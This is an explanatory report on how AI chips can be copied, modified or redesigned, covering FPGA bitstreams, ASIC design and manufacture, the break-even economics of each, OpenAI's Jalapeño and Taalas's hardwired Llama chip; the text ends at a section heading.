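In Verilog, the core of a cell is one line, `total <= total + a * b;`, which updates the total at the next tick. A few more lines pass the numbers on and reset the total, and a short module makes four copies of the cell and connects them.

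The FPGA maker's software then goes through these steps:

- **Synthesis** turns the text into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Each cell's multiplication and addition go into a DSP block, each number on its way to a neighbour gets eight flip-flops, and the control logic goes into lookup tables.
- **Placement** assigns every component to a particular block on the chip.
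- **Routing** picks the wires and switches that connect them.
- **Timing analysis** adds up the delays along each path between flip-flops. If the slowest path takes 5 nanoseconds, the clock can't run faster than 200 megahertz.
- The software finally writes all the table contents and switch settings into the bitstream.

Placement starts from a random arrangement, so the same source code can produce circuits that run at different speeds. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), Kuon and Rose built every circuit five times from different starting points and kept the fastest version.

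Building a large design can take hours and can fail. Yang and colleagues wanted to add support for a new number format to a circuit that runs language models. The bigger circuit left too little room for the wires of its vector unit, which handles steps such as normalisation, so the software could not route it. They halved the width of the vector unit, which slowed some models. A change that is easy to write in source code can therefore make another part of the circuit worse.

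### What copies and what doesn't

A bitstream works on only one model of FPGA, but it runs immediately on another chip of that model if the board is of the same kind. The copier needs neither the source code nor the build software.

A bitstream may not work properly even on another FPGA of the same model. A different board may connect the chip's pins to different parts, so a signal meant for memory could arrive somewhere else. Makers also test finished FPGAs and sell them in speed grades, and a bitstream that works on a fast chip may give errors on a slow one.

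Changing a design is harder than copying it, because the FPGA's configuration file is in a proprietary format and has no names or comments explaining what each part does. Engineers have worked out the formats for some chips, but they can recover only something like the netlist, not the original source.

The bitstream alone usually isn't enough to copy an AI design. Yang and colleagues could run six language models on one board with the same bitstream because the weights were stored in the board's memory, not in the circuit. They also used their own compiler to prepare each model for the board. Someone copying the system would need the bitstream and either the weights already processed by the compiler or the original weights and the compiler itself.

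Source code is much easier to move. Every maker's software interprets the line `total + a * b` the same way. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) notes that modern FPGAs from different vendors have the same basic parts, including small tables with registers, memory, DSP blocks and layers of wiring, though the sizes differ. Someone moving the design has to rebuild it for the new chip and then check the timing again. Darvishi explains that delays through the programmable switches vary with placement and routing, and that engineers can't predict them well beforehand. A design that ran at 200 megahertz on the old chip may need extra flip-flops to break up slow paths on the new one.

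The engineer also has to replace everything that refers to one maker's blocks. These usually include the clock circuits, the memory controller and the connection to the host computer, but they can also include the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues describe a common trick for computing two products with one AMD DSP block when both weights, w₁ and w₂, multiply the same number a:

(w₁ × 2¹⁸ + w₂) × a = (w₁ × a) × 2¹⁸ + w₂ × a

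The product of two 8-bit numbers has at most 16 bits, so the two results occupy separate parts of the output (with a small correction when the lower one is negative). This halves the number of blocks, but it requires a multiplier 27 bits wide. On a chip with a narrower multiplier, the engineer needs another arrangement or twice as many blocks.

### Locking a bitstream

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off. The board therefore stores the configuration file, called the bitstream, in a separate memory chip and loads it at every start, which gives someone with physical access to the board a chance to read it.

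Encryption is the usual defence against copying. The designer encrypts the bitstream with a secret key and stores the key inside the FPGA, where outsiders should not be able to read it. The FPGA decrypts the bitstream as it loads. A copier who reads the memory chip gets scrambled data that won't work on another FPGA without the key. Bitstream encryption protects only the circuit, so weights in the board's main memory need separate protection.

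Authentication protects against tampering. The designer attaches a code or digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the FPGA checks it before accepting the configuration file. *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* (2025), from the US think tank the Atlantic Council, describes secure boot, a version that checks the configuration at startup. This kind of protection has failed on some older devices.

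Authentication can also change who controls the chip. On many FPGAs, a designer can permanently set the chip to reject any bitstream without a valid signature. The chip's owner then can't load a different circuit unless the keyholder signs it, even though the hardware is as reconfigurable as before.

### Soft cores and an open TPU

Engineers rarely design every part of a circuit themselves. They often use soft cores, which are ready-made circuit descriptions of components such as processors. FPGA makers supply some, including AMD's MicroBlaze processor, for their own chips. Others are open, so anyone can download, change and rebuild them. Kuon and Rose took some of their test circuits from OpenCores, a public collection of such designs.

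In June 2026 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab described an attempt to put an open version of Google's first TPU on an FPGA board that costs about $300. The project started from OpenTPU, a Python program from the University of California, Santa Barbara that simulates the chip's behaviour. AI coding agents wrote most of the new code in SystemVerilog, an extended version of Verilog, while a person directed them and reviewed the changes.

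The agents started with small exercises, such as blinking a light and communicating with the board's USB chip. Then, in seven phases, they translated the grid of multipliers, weight memory, instruction decoder and other parts. Within a few days, the new design produced the same answer in simulation as the Python program. The physical board was harder because of quirks in the maker's build software and the USB chip. The lab connected lights on the board to internal states of the circuit so a person could see what the simulation couldn't show.

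The finished circuit gave correct results on a test of 200 vectors. It was about twice as fast as the Python simulator, or four times as fast excluding the time spent moving data over USB, but simulating a chip in Python is a very slow way to multiply matrices. An ordinary CPU with a good mathematics library was faster than the circuit on small inputs.

The lab reproduced the TPU's published architecture, not Google's circuit description, which is secret. The result is much slower than the real chip. But the lab thinks the main obstacle for small institutions was always labour, including months spent learning the FPGA makers' tools, and in this project the agents did much of that work. One person with a cheap board can increasingly copy and change open circuit designs.

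### What reconfigurability costs

In a classic study, Kuon and Rose measured the gap between FPGAs and fixed circuits (ASICs). They built a set of test circuits on an Altera FPGA and designed each one as an ASIC, using 90-nanometre manufacturing processes for both. They dropped any circuit for which the two sets of tools produced register counts that differed by more than 5%, because the comparison would have been unfair.

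Circuits that used only lookup tables and flip-flops took up an average of 35 times as much area on the FPGA. Signals took three to four times as long to pass through them, and dynamic power, the power a chip uses when its signals change, was about 14 times as high. The area gap fell to as little as 18 times when circuits could also use the FPGA's fixed multipliers and memories, and Kuon and Rose estimated that heavy use of those blocks could bring it below five times. This estimate is the most relevant to AI, because matrix multiplication needs many multipliers and a lot of memory. It is also consistent with the fourfold gap for neural networks in Sudarshan and colleagues' carbon model.

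*Monolithic 3D FPGAs Utilizing Back-End-of-Line Configuration Memories* (2025) reports that FPGA designs still take up 9 times the area of an ASIC and run 3 to 6 times slower. The memory cells that hold the configuration can fill more than half the area of each tile (the chip's repeating unit), and the wiring accounts for about three-quarters of the dynamic power.

*Low-Power Spiking Neural Network Acceleration with Differential Time Representation* (2026) provides a more recent comparison, between FPGA and ASIC versions of the same accelerator for a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. In one test, the FPGA used 3.325 watts at 328 megahertz, and the ASIC used 0.245 watts at 642 megahertz. The ASIC used about a fourteenth of the power and ran almost twice as fast, so it needed about 27 times less energy per result. In other tests, the ratio was as high as 37. However,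 nobody has manufactured this ASIC, so its figures come from design software and a predictive model of a manufacturing process and are less certain than those for the FPGA.

### Language models on FPGAs

FPGAs compare better with GPUs than with ASICs, since GPUs also give up some efficiency for flexibility. Microsoft has used FPGAs in production for years. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the company's Project Brainwave, which ran neural networks on FPGAs for Bing search, where answers had to arrive quickly.

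Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the South Korean company HyperAccel, ran language models on an AMD board from 2021 using MXFP4, a format standardised in 2023. MXFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and gives every group of 32 weights a shared 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. No chip made before 2023 has circuits for this format, but the researchers added them to the board by loading a new bitstream. The models then generated text 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as with 16-bit weights.

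They also tested an Nvidia A40, a GPU from 2020, which has no circuits for MXFP4 either. It used a software kernel that keeps the weights in 4 bits in memory and converts them just before multiplying. With short texts, the A40 generated tokens 2.7 times as fast as the FPGA on average and used 1.75 times as much energy per token. With texts of about 16,000 tokens, it was 4.2 times as fast and used 1.18 times as much energy per token. So a software update gave the GPU most of the benefit of the new format, and the FPGA's remaining advantage was lower energy use.

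He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LUT-LLM*, found that an Nvidia A100 running well-tuned software was already at least twice as fast as the best earlier FPGA designs. They tried to regain the lead for FPGAs by replacing most multiplications with table lookups, because FPGAs have many small memories spread among their circuits.

The method groups numbers into pairs and replaces each pair with the closest of a few standard ones. If the input pair is (6, 3) and the closest standard pair is (6, 2), the chip looks up the stored result for (6, 2). With weights of (1, 3), the stored result is 12, while the exact answer is 15. There are 64 standard pairs for inputs and 16 for weights, so each table needs only 1,024 results. Further training makes up for most of the errors. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 30.8%, compared with 33.1% for the original.

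The model was Qwen 3 1.7B, very small by current standards. On AMD's V80 FPGA it generated text 1.1 times as fast as on an A100 with 4-bit weights and produced at least three times as many tokens per unit of energy. For a model with 32 billion weights, He and colleagues estimate that the FPGA would run at only 0.8 times the A100's speed at 4 bits.

*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports the most impressive result, in which an FPGA produced 643 tokens per second at 0.044 joules each, while an Nvidia RTX 5090 produced 407 at 0.403 joules each. The comparison needs caution because the GPU used 32-bit arithmetic while the FPGA used integers, and the power sensors on the two cards had not been calibrated against each other. The paper notes that lower precision would have cut the GPU's energy use.

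All three tests also had the chip serve one user at a time. In a data centre, a GPU can batch requests and use each weight it reads from memory for all of them. Patel and Singh conclude that FPGAs can't compete there and are best suited to small devices and to services that need fast, predictable responses for a few simultaneous users. FPGAs can also work alongside GPUs. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives FPGAs the steps that mostly search and move stored data. This cut energy use by a factor of 1.11 to 1.61 for several methods that make attention read only part of the text.

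### Why FPGAs have not become a route to frontier training

Training needs far more arithmetic than FPGAs can supply. By He and colleagues' figures, the V80 can do at most 5.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second in their design, compared with 312 trillion for the A100, which is several generations old. Patel and Singh estimate that training the 2024 model Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 A100s could do that in about 23 days. The same number of V80s would need almost four years and, at the two chips' rated power, about 37 times as much energy. Real systems run below these speeds, but no plausible difference in efficiency would close a 59-fold gap.

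Table lookups don't solve this. He et al. calculate their tables in advance from finished weights, but training changes the weights at every step, so the tables would immediately be out of date.

Memory is another obstacle. The board that Yang and colleagues used has 16 gigabytes, too little to run some models of 8 billion weights in 16-bit form with long texts, let alone train them. It reads memory at 460 gigabytes per second, while current data-centre GPUs read several terabytes per second. Researchers also change their models and kernels constantly. They can test a change on a GPU within minutes, but on an FPGA a change to the circuit requires another long build that may fail.

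A country or company without access to advanced GPUs therefore couldn't train a leading model on FPGAs instead. It could use FPGAs to run small models, and the energy savings could matter in devices with a limited power supply.

### Who makes FPGAs

Altera and the FPGA pioneer Xilinx, now part of AMD, have long been the two main FPGA makers. Lattice and Microchip are smaller US suppliers. The Atlantic Council puts the whole market at about $10 billion, or 1.4% of worldwide chip sales. (Its text gives the share as 0.02%, which doesn't match its own figures.) FPGAs are more important than their share of sales suggests because they are used in phone networks, cars, data centres and weapons, and products designed around one model can't easily switch to another.

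Most FPGAs come from older factories, typically using 16- to 28-nanometre processes, and one model may stay in production for over 20 years. China is adding a lot of factory capacity of this kind, and its government supports FPGA companies including Anlogic, Gowin and Pango. These companies began with simple, cheap chips and are gradually moving to more complex, expensive ones. Pango has become Huawei's largest FPGA supplier.

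The Atlantic Council expects this growth to lower prices while making US buyers more dependent on suppliers that China's government could pressure. It divides the risks into cost, availability and security. It is least worried about cost, because military buyers would pay more and carmakers could absorb large price increases. An earthquake or war in Taiwan, or Chinese export restrictions, could stop supplies. On security, an industry source told the researchers that attacking an FPGA through its configuration is easier than getting into the foundry TSMC.

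The analysis recommends that the US government collect data on FPGA supplies, fund security research, stockpile critical FPGA models and plan for shortages. It advises against export controls on older chipmaking equipment because that equipment is already widespread in China and the controls would be hard to enforce. Some of its other claims have little evidence behind them. For example, its finding that most FPGA companies spend too little on building trust in their chips is based on one anonymous interview and a private discussion among industry experts.

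China has made progress in ordinary FPGAs but may not yet be able to make the kind used in the language-model tests. The V80 uses a 7-nanometre process, and both it and the board that Yang and colleagues used depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips next to the processor. To make an equivalent, a Chinese company would need much the same advanced manufacturing and memory as a company making AI accelerators, but its FPGAs would provide far less computing power.

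## What it takes to reproduce an application-specific chip

An engineer can try a circuit description on an FPGA within hours, but making an ASIC from it requires a far more detailed design, a factory that accepts the order, and months of waiting. Copying an existing ASIC has the same requirements, and stolen or published design files meet only some of them.

### From specification to layout

The design of a programmable accelerator starts with a specification of the operations the chip must perform, its number formats, its memory, and its limits on power and cost. Someone copying the chip can often piece together much of this from published papers and customer manuals, but the reasons behind the choices are harder to find. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, for example, multiply matrices on large grids of arithmetic units. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) point out in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that such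 grids perform poorly on awkwardly shaped matrices.

Suppose a matrix has 300 columns. A grid 256 units wide needs two passes, which have room for 512 columns, so 41% of the capacity goes unused. A grid 64 units wide needs five passes, which have room for 320, so 6% goes unused. But the smaller grid uses each number fewer times before fetching the next, which uses more energy. Designers make such choices by simulating the models they expect to run. A copier without those simulations has to trust the original designers' choice.

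Engineers then write the circuit description and test it in simulation. Someone copying the chip also needs the tests, because without them it is very hard to tell whether a small change has broken something. Even a complete set of a company's own files may lack parts of the design, since chip companies license blocks such as memory controllers and high-speed links from specialist suppliers.

Synthesis software then builds every operation from standard cells. In its simplest form, an 8-bit multiplier takes 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders. The placement and routing programs also have to distribute the clock signal and fit the wires into a dozen or more layers of metal. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of this software.

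The copier needs chip design software, people who can use it, and the foundry's standard cell library and process design kit. The kit contains the rules for drawing shapes and the electrical models of the transistors. Foundries give these kits to customers under confidentiality agreements.

### Why a layout fits only one process

Another foundry can't print a finished layout unchanged, because each process has its own minimum widths, spacings and layers. Suppose the lowest wires repeat every 30 nanometres at one foundry and every 33 at another, while the transistors repeat every 50 nanometres at both. Enlarging the layout by 10% would make the wires fit but put the transistors in the wrong places. Even if every shape obeyed the new rules, the transistors would switch at different speeds, so signals that arrived on time in the original chip might arrive late. Engineers therefore have to resynthesise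 the circuit description with the new foundry's cells and redo the layout.

Tesla needs two layouts for AI5, a chip for its cars and robots that both TSMC and Samsung are due to make, even though it owns the design and has the cooperation of both foundries. The two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", chief executive Elon Musk wrote in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*.

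AI has greatly reduced the labor needed for part of this work. Moving Nvidia's library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to a new process used to take eight engineers about ten months. A program called NB-Cell, which learns by trial and error, now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. That comparison leaves out the time it took to build the program. The cells are also only one part of a layout, and anyone using a tool like this still needs the new process's design rules, which a foundry gives only to customers it has accepted.

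### Masks, wafers and packaging

At tape-out, the design team sends the layout to the foundry. For an advanced process, a set of masks costs millions of dollars. The foundry then spends months building up the layers on a silicon wafer. It follows a recipe of temperatures, chemicals and timings that isn't in the layout file, so even someone with the masks would need a factory running the same recipe to copy the chip.

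Few companies own such a factory. In 2018, Hwang put the cost of an advanced one at up to $20 billion, which helps explain why Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay others to make them. A foundry can refuse to make a copied chip, and US export law limits which orders it may accept.

The chips then need packaging, which can involve several more suppliers. One example is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI and the US chip company Broadcom unveiled in June 2026. TSMC makes its main die on a 3-nanometre process called N3P, and a smaller die for outside connections on a related process, N3E. Shan and colleagues think that Samsung supplies the high-bandwidth memory. A packaging method called CoWoS puts the dies and memory side by side on a shared base that carries the wires between them.

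The main die also has spare capacity, so OpenAI can switch off a faulty core or memory channel and still use the chip. Someone copying Jalapeño would need layouts for two processes, the test programs that find the faults, a supply of the latest memory, and a company that can do the packaging.

### Stealing, reconstructing or redesigning a chip

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding stole more than 2,000 confidential pages by uploading them to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described the architecture and workings of Google's TPUs, its GPU systems, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding was also starting an AI company in China, and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer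 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The files could have saved a design team a lot of trial and error, and the software secrets may have been worth as much as the chip secrets. But to make chips from them, the company would still have needed experienced chip engineers, a layout and a foundry. Even a complete TPU layout would have been awkward to use, because it would fit only a process at TSMC, which makes Google's TPUs.

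A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

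Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors first brought charges in March 2024, eleven months after the last of those uploads, which was too late to stop the copying.

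Someone without the design files can try to copy a chip by working from a finished one. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each layer and uses software to work out the transistors and connections. Enthusiasts did this with the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, and turned the result into a working simulation. A current AI chip can have more than 100 billion transistors, almost 30 million times as many, and its smallest wires are too narrow to see with an optical microscope.

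As with a decoded bitstream, even a perfect reconstruction gives the copier only a network of gates, laid out for the original foundry's process. Competitors can still learn from a chip this way, or copy a small part of it. In *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992), a US appeals court upheld damages of about $25 million against AMD for infringing Brooktree's patents and copying the layout of a memory cell. The cell had only ten transistors, but Brooktree's chip repeated it thousands of times. A 1984 US law protects chip layouts for ten years but allows competitors to take a chip apart and use what they learn in an original design.

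Designing a new chip with the same function avoids most of these problems, and it works unusually well for AI. The new chip only has to run the same models at a reasonable speed and cost, once someone has ported the software. Its circuits, and even its instructions, can differ from the original's.

OpenAI's Jalapeño also reproduces what an Nvidia GPU does, at least for inference, without copying Nvidia's circuit. Its grid of multipliers works much like the TPU's, and it runs OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, all of which also run on Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI also got the chip to run the video game Doom, as a joke. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on the three models as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI supplied these figures, and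 Shan and colleagues watched test runs in the lab. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, but they find Jalapeño ahead of Rubin in output per megawatt too.

### How many chips make an ASIC worthwhile

All three methods lead to a large bill before the first usable chip exists, so the economics depend on how many chips the buyer needs. If F is the one-off cost of a design and u is the cost of each unit, then n units cost F + un. Setting the cost of an ASIC equal to the cost of an FPGA and solving for n gives the break-even point. The ASIC is cheaper above

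n = (F_ASIC − F_FPGA) / (u_FPGA − u_ASIC)

Suppose a hypothetical ASIC costs $30 million to develop and $100 per chip, while an FPGA version costs $1 million to develop and $3,000 per chip. The break-even point is 10,000 units, which is the $29 million difference in development cost divided by the $2,900 difference in cost per chip. For 1,000 units, the ASIC would cost $30.1 million and the FPGAs $4 million. For 100,000 units, the ASIC would cost $40 million and the FPGAs $301 million.

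Small changes in the assumptions shift the break-even point substantially. If it takes four FPGAs to match one ASIC, the FPGA cost per unit rises to $12,000 and the ASIC is cheaper above about 2,400 units. If instead fixing a serious bug in the first ASIC costs another $10 million, the break-even point rises to about 13,400 units.

The break-even point shifts most when the task changes. If the buyer needs a different circuit after two years, the FPGA owner pays another $1 million for development and keeps the same chips, while the ASIC owner pays for a second design and a second batch. The break-even point is then about 20,700 units. A programmable accelerator largely avoids these repeat costs, which is one reason the leading AI companies' ASICs are programmable.

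OpenAI's alternative to an ASIC is a GPU, and it needs chips in very large numbers. Shan and colleagues report that a Jalapeño system of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, one gigawatt would power 800,000 chips, ignoring cooling. If the development programme cost $500 million (again a made-up figure), it would add $625 to the cost of each chip. A government laboratory that wanted only 1,000 chips would pay $500,000 per chip in development costs. Copying could lower that figure, but even a small share of it would be hard to justify when GPUs are for sale.

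### Jalapeño's nine months

Development time matters for custom AI chips because models change every few months. Designing an ASIC from scratch typically takes 1.5 to 2 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Broadcom had taken Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed this was the fastest development of any high-performance ASIC. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and provided networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

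Shan and colleagues report that it took about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The nine-month figure can also be right if it counts from February 2025, since the team had more than half a year before then to recruit people and, presumably, decide what to build. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses its own logic extensively from one custom chip to the next. A new company without such a partner would have much more to design.

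It also takes many months to get from tape-out to a working service. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had been working with chips for only three months, so making and packaging the first ones took about half a year. A revised version that does about 25% more work per watt was already in the factory. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production scheduled for 2027 to come late that year.

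Jalapeño would take about 22 months from the start of design in February 2025 to deployment at the end of 2026, compared with 15 months for Google's first TPU. That is still quick for a far more complex chip. But the nine-month figure covers less than half of those 22 months, and the later stages depend heavily on the foundry and other suppliers.

### What AI speeds up, and what it doesn't

OpenAI credits some of the speed to its own models, which it used to explore different ways to build parts of the circuit, shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and checking, and improve the arithmetic units. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the units for other parallel calculations 8% smaller. These reductions are useful, but they don't show how many months AI saved. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, and OpenAI also had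 a lot of money, a skilled team and Broadcom's existing circuits.

Nvidia has had similar results. Its chief scientist, William Dally, says that AI has produced some circuits 20% to 30% better than human designs, with arrangements no person would have thought of. Nvidia has also trained language models on the circuit descriptions of every GPU it has designed, so that junior engineers can ask them how a part works. An outsider doesn't have those descriptions to train on. But Dally told Tom's Hardware that AI is a long way from designing a chip without people, and that the slowest part is verification, or checking that the design does what it should.

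Verification takes up about half of the time in a typical project, according to a Siemens EDA survey of 604 engineers and other participants. Even if AI eliminated all the other design work, such a project would still take about half as long as before. Verification also often misses flaws. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on ASICs and similar chips reported that the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

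The decline looks even longer in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, which gives a historical level of about 30% and then 24% in the survey before 2024. However, Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so only the last two surveys can be compared reliably. The latest survey had 320 respondents working on such chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens EDA also sells verification software, though it warns that the survey can't explain the decline. It does report that designs now combine more processors, software and security requirements, which interact in more ways.

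Each new version of the chip needs at least some new masks and more time in the factory. Faster design therefore helps an ASIC team most if AI also gets better at finding mistakes before tape-out. Otherwise, the team sends its first design to the factory sooner but has to send corrected versions more often.

The old belief that application-specific chips are hard to reproduce is now only partly true. A rich company with an experienced partner and manufacturing capacity at TSMC can design a competitive AI chip in about a year. Someone copying a chip with good AI tools might finish the design almost as quickly, but couldn't make the chip without access to a foundry.

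### What Nvidia's open design changed

In 2017 Nvidia published the design of its Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), a circuit for running trained neural networks in products such as cars and cameras. The release included the Verilog description, tests and software, so a copier no longer had to steal or reconstruct them. Hwang expected this to make specialised AI hardware cheaper because other companies could manufacture the same design.

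The break-even formula shows roughly how much an open design can help. Suppose the $30 million cost of the ASIC in the example consists of $15 million for the architecture, circuit description and verification, $7 million for the layout, and $8 million for masks and testing. A free and fully tested design would remove the first $15 million and lower the break-even point from 10,000 units to about 4,800, but the buyer would still need the remaining $15 million and a foundry.

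The real saving would be smaller, because NVDLA is only one block of a chip. Its users have to add a processor to control it, a connection to memory and everything else the product needs, then verify that the parts work together. Nvidia also designed it mainly for convolution, the operation that dominated image recognition in 2017. It has no dedicated unit for attention, which today's language models depend on.

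Nvidia can't withdraw the design now that others have copies, and it can't stop people from modifying them. Because the design is text rather than a layout, a company can have it made at any foundry that will take the order. A small version doesn't need the latest process, so an older factory could make a useful chip for a camera that recognises objects. Small versions also fit on an FPGA, which requires no foundry order. Only the few foundries with the most advanced processes can make a chip that competes with Jalapeño or a current GPU, whether or not the design is free.

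Free circuit descriptions may also matter less as AI agents get better at writing new ones. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's TPU project was an early example. If writing and checking a circuit comes to take little work, keeping the description secret will protect a chip company less, and the layout, masks and factory will make up more of the cost of copying a chip.

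## Chips with one AI model built into the circuit

OpenAI's Jalapeño can run a new model once someone has ported the software. Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, gives up that ability in exchange for speed. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and can't load any other base model, because the model's 8 billion weights are part of the circuit.

### How Taalas turns a model into a chip

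A GPU has to read a model's weights from memory for every token it generates. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Nvidia's H200 GPU reads about 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 300 tokens per second for a single user. Nvidia's figure for this model is around 230, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

Taalas stores the weights where the chip does its arithmetic, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. It uses mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set by the masks that print the chip. In the simplest kind, a wire means 1 and a missing wire means 0. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that one transistor stores four bits and does the associated multiplication, but Taalas keeps the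 method secret.

Multiplying by a fixed number is also easier than multiplying by an arbitrary one. To multiply x by 5, a circuit can shift x two binary places to the left, which gives 4x, and then add x. The shift needs only wires, so a single addition replaces the 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders of a general 8-bit multiplier. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a research design for hardwired models, uses this method to shrink each multiply-and-add unit to about a fifth of its usual area. Taalas may use a different method.

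A foundry builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so the foundry can reuse nearly all the masks. Taalas says it can produce working cards within two months of receiving a new model's weights. That is much faster than developing a normal ASIC because the architecture, most of the layout and most of the verification are already finished.

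The two-month figure is still the company's own estimate. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspected a long lead time because Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and the HC1 in February 2026. Most of that gap probably went into designing the platform itself, so it is weak evidence against the estimate. The second model is a better test. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the same platform to reach the company's labs in spring 2026, but in August SiliconANGLE's account of the HC1 still mentioned only Llama 3.1 8B.

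### What the HC1 achieved

TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, which is older than the one it uses for Jalapeño. The chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a foundry can print in one piece. A card with one chip draws about 200 watts. Taalas had about two dozen employees and spent $30 million developing the chip, which is very little for one this size.

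The published speeds for Llama 3.1 8B are as follows.

| Hardware | Tokens per second for each user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia |

Taalas tested with about 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Journalists who tried its online chatbot got similar speeds. Heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens per second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. When CNX Software's reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

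The speed is real, but the table makes the HC1 look better than it is in two ways. First, Taalas stores most of the model at low precision, using a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values, while a 16-bit weight can take 65,536. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers worse than those from the same model on a GPU, but doesn't say by how much. The HC1 therefore runs a somewhat worse model than some of its competitors in the table.

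The table's other problem is that it counts tokens for one user, which leaves out what a GPU gains from batching requests. Cost per token is a fairer comparison. *Hardwired*, by aicentral, gives Taalas's claimed cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens and puts Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at roughly 2 cents on comparable models. By those figures, a Blackwell GPU costs less than three times as much per token as the HC1, even though the HC1 is 48 times as fast for a single user.

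### What the owner can still change

The HC1 stores attention's keys and values for each token in rewritable memory (SRAM) next to the fixed weights. The owner can adjust the length of text the chip handles. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that hardwiring the weights doesn't help with handling the keys and values, because they are different in every conversation.

This keeps the maximum context length fairly low. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, and SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit. If the weights use 8 billion of the HC1's transistors, as Bajic's account implies, and the other 45 billion all went into SRAM, the chip would have about 0.9 gigabytes of it, enough for around 14,000 tokens at one byte per number. The real limit must be lower because the chip needs transistors for other things. On a GPU, Llama 3.1 can handle 128,000 tokens. The chip is therefore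 poorly suited to long sessions with AI agents, which now dominate the traffic according to Quilici and colleagues.

The SRAM can also hold LoRA's thin grids, usually called adapters. The chip computes W + BA as a GPU would, except that W is fixed in the circuit. An owner could switch between an adapter for legal documents and one for customer service.

Taalas's chips may be more adjustable than the company has announced. xpu.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency*, an analyst's reading of the technology, describes "codebooks", which are short tables of values in rewritable memory. For each weight, the ROM stores a position in a table instead of the value itself. If entry 5 changes from 0.50 to 0.55, every weight that points to entry 5 changes with it. The analysis also describes switches that the chip sets when it starts up, which connect ready-made blocks in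 different orders. It concludes that one chip could run several fine-tuned versions of the model it was made for. But an owner can't use a codebook to change one weight without changing the millions of others that share its entry, so this method is much less precise than ordinary fine-tuning.

### A trillion weights on fifty chips

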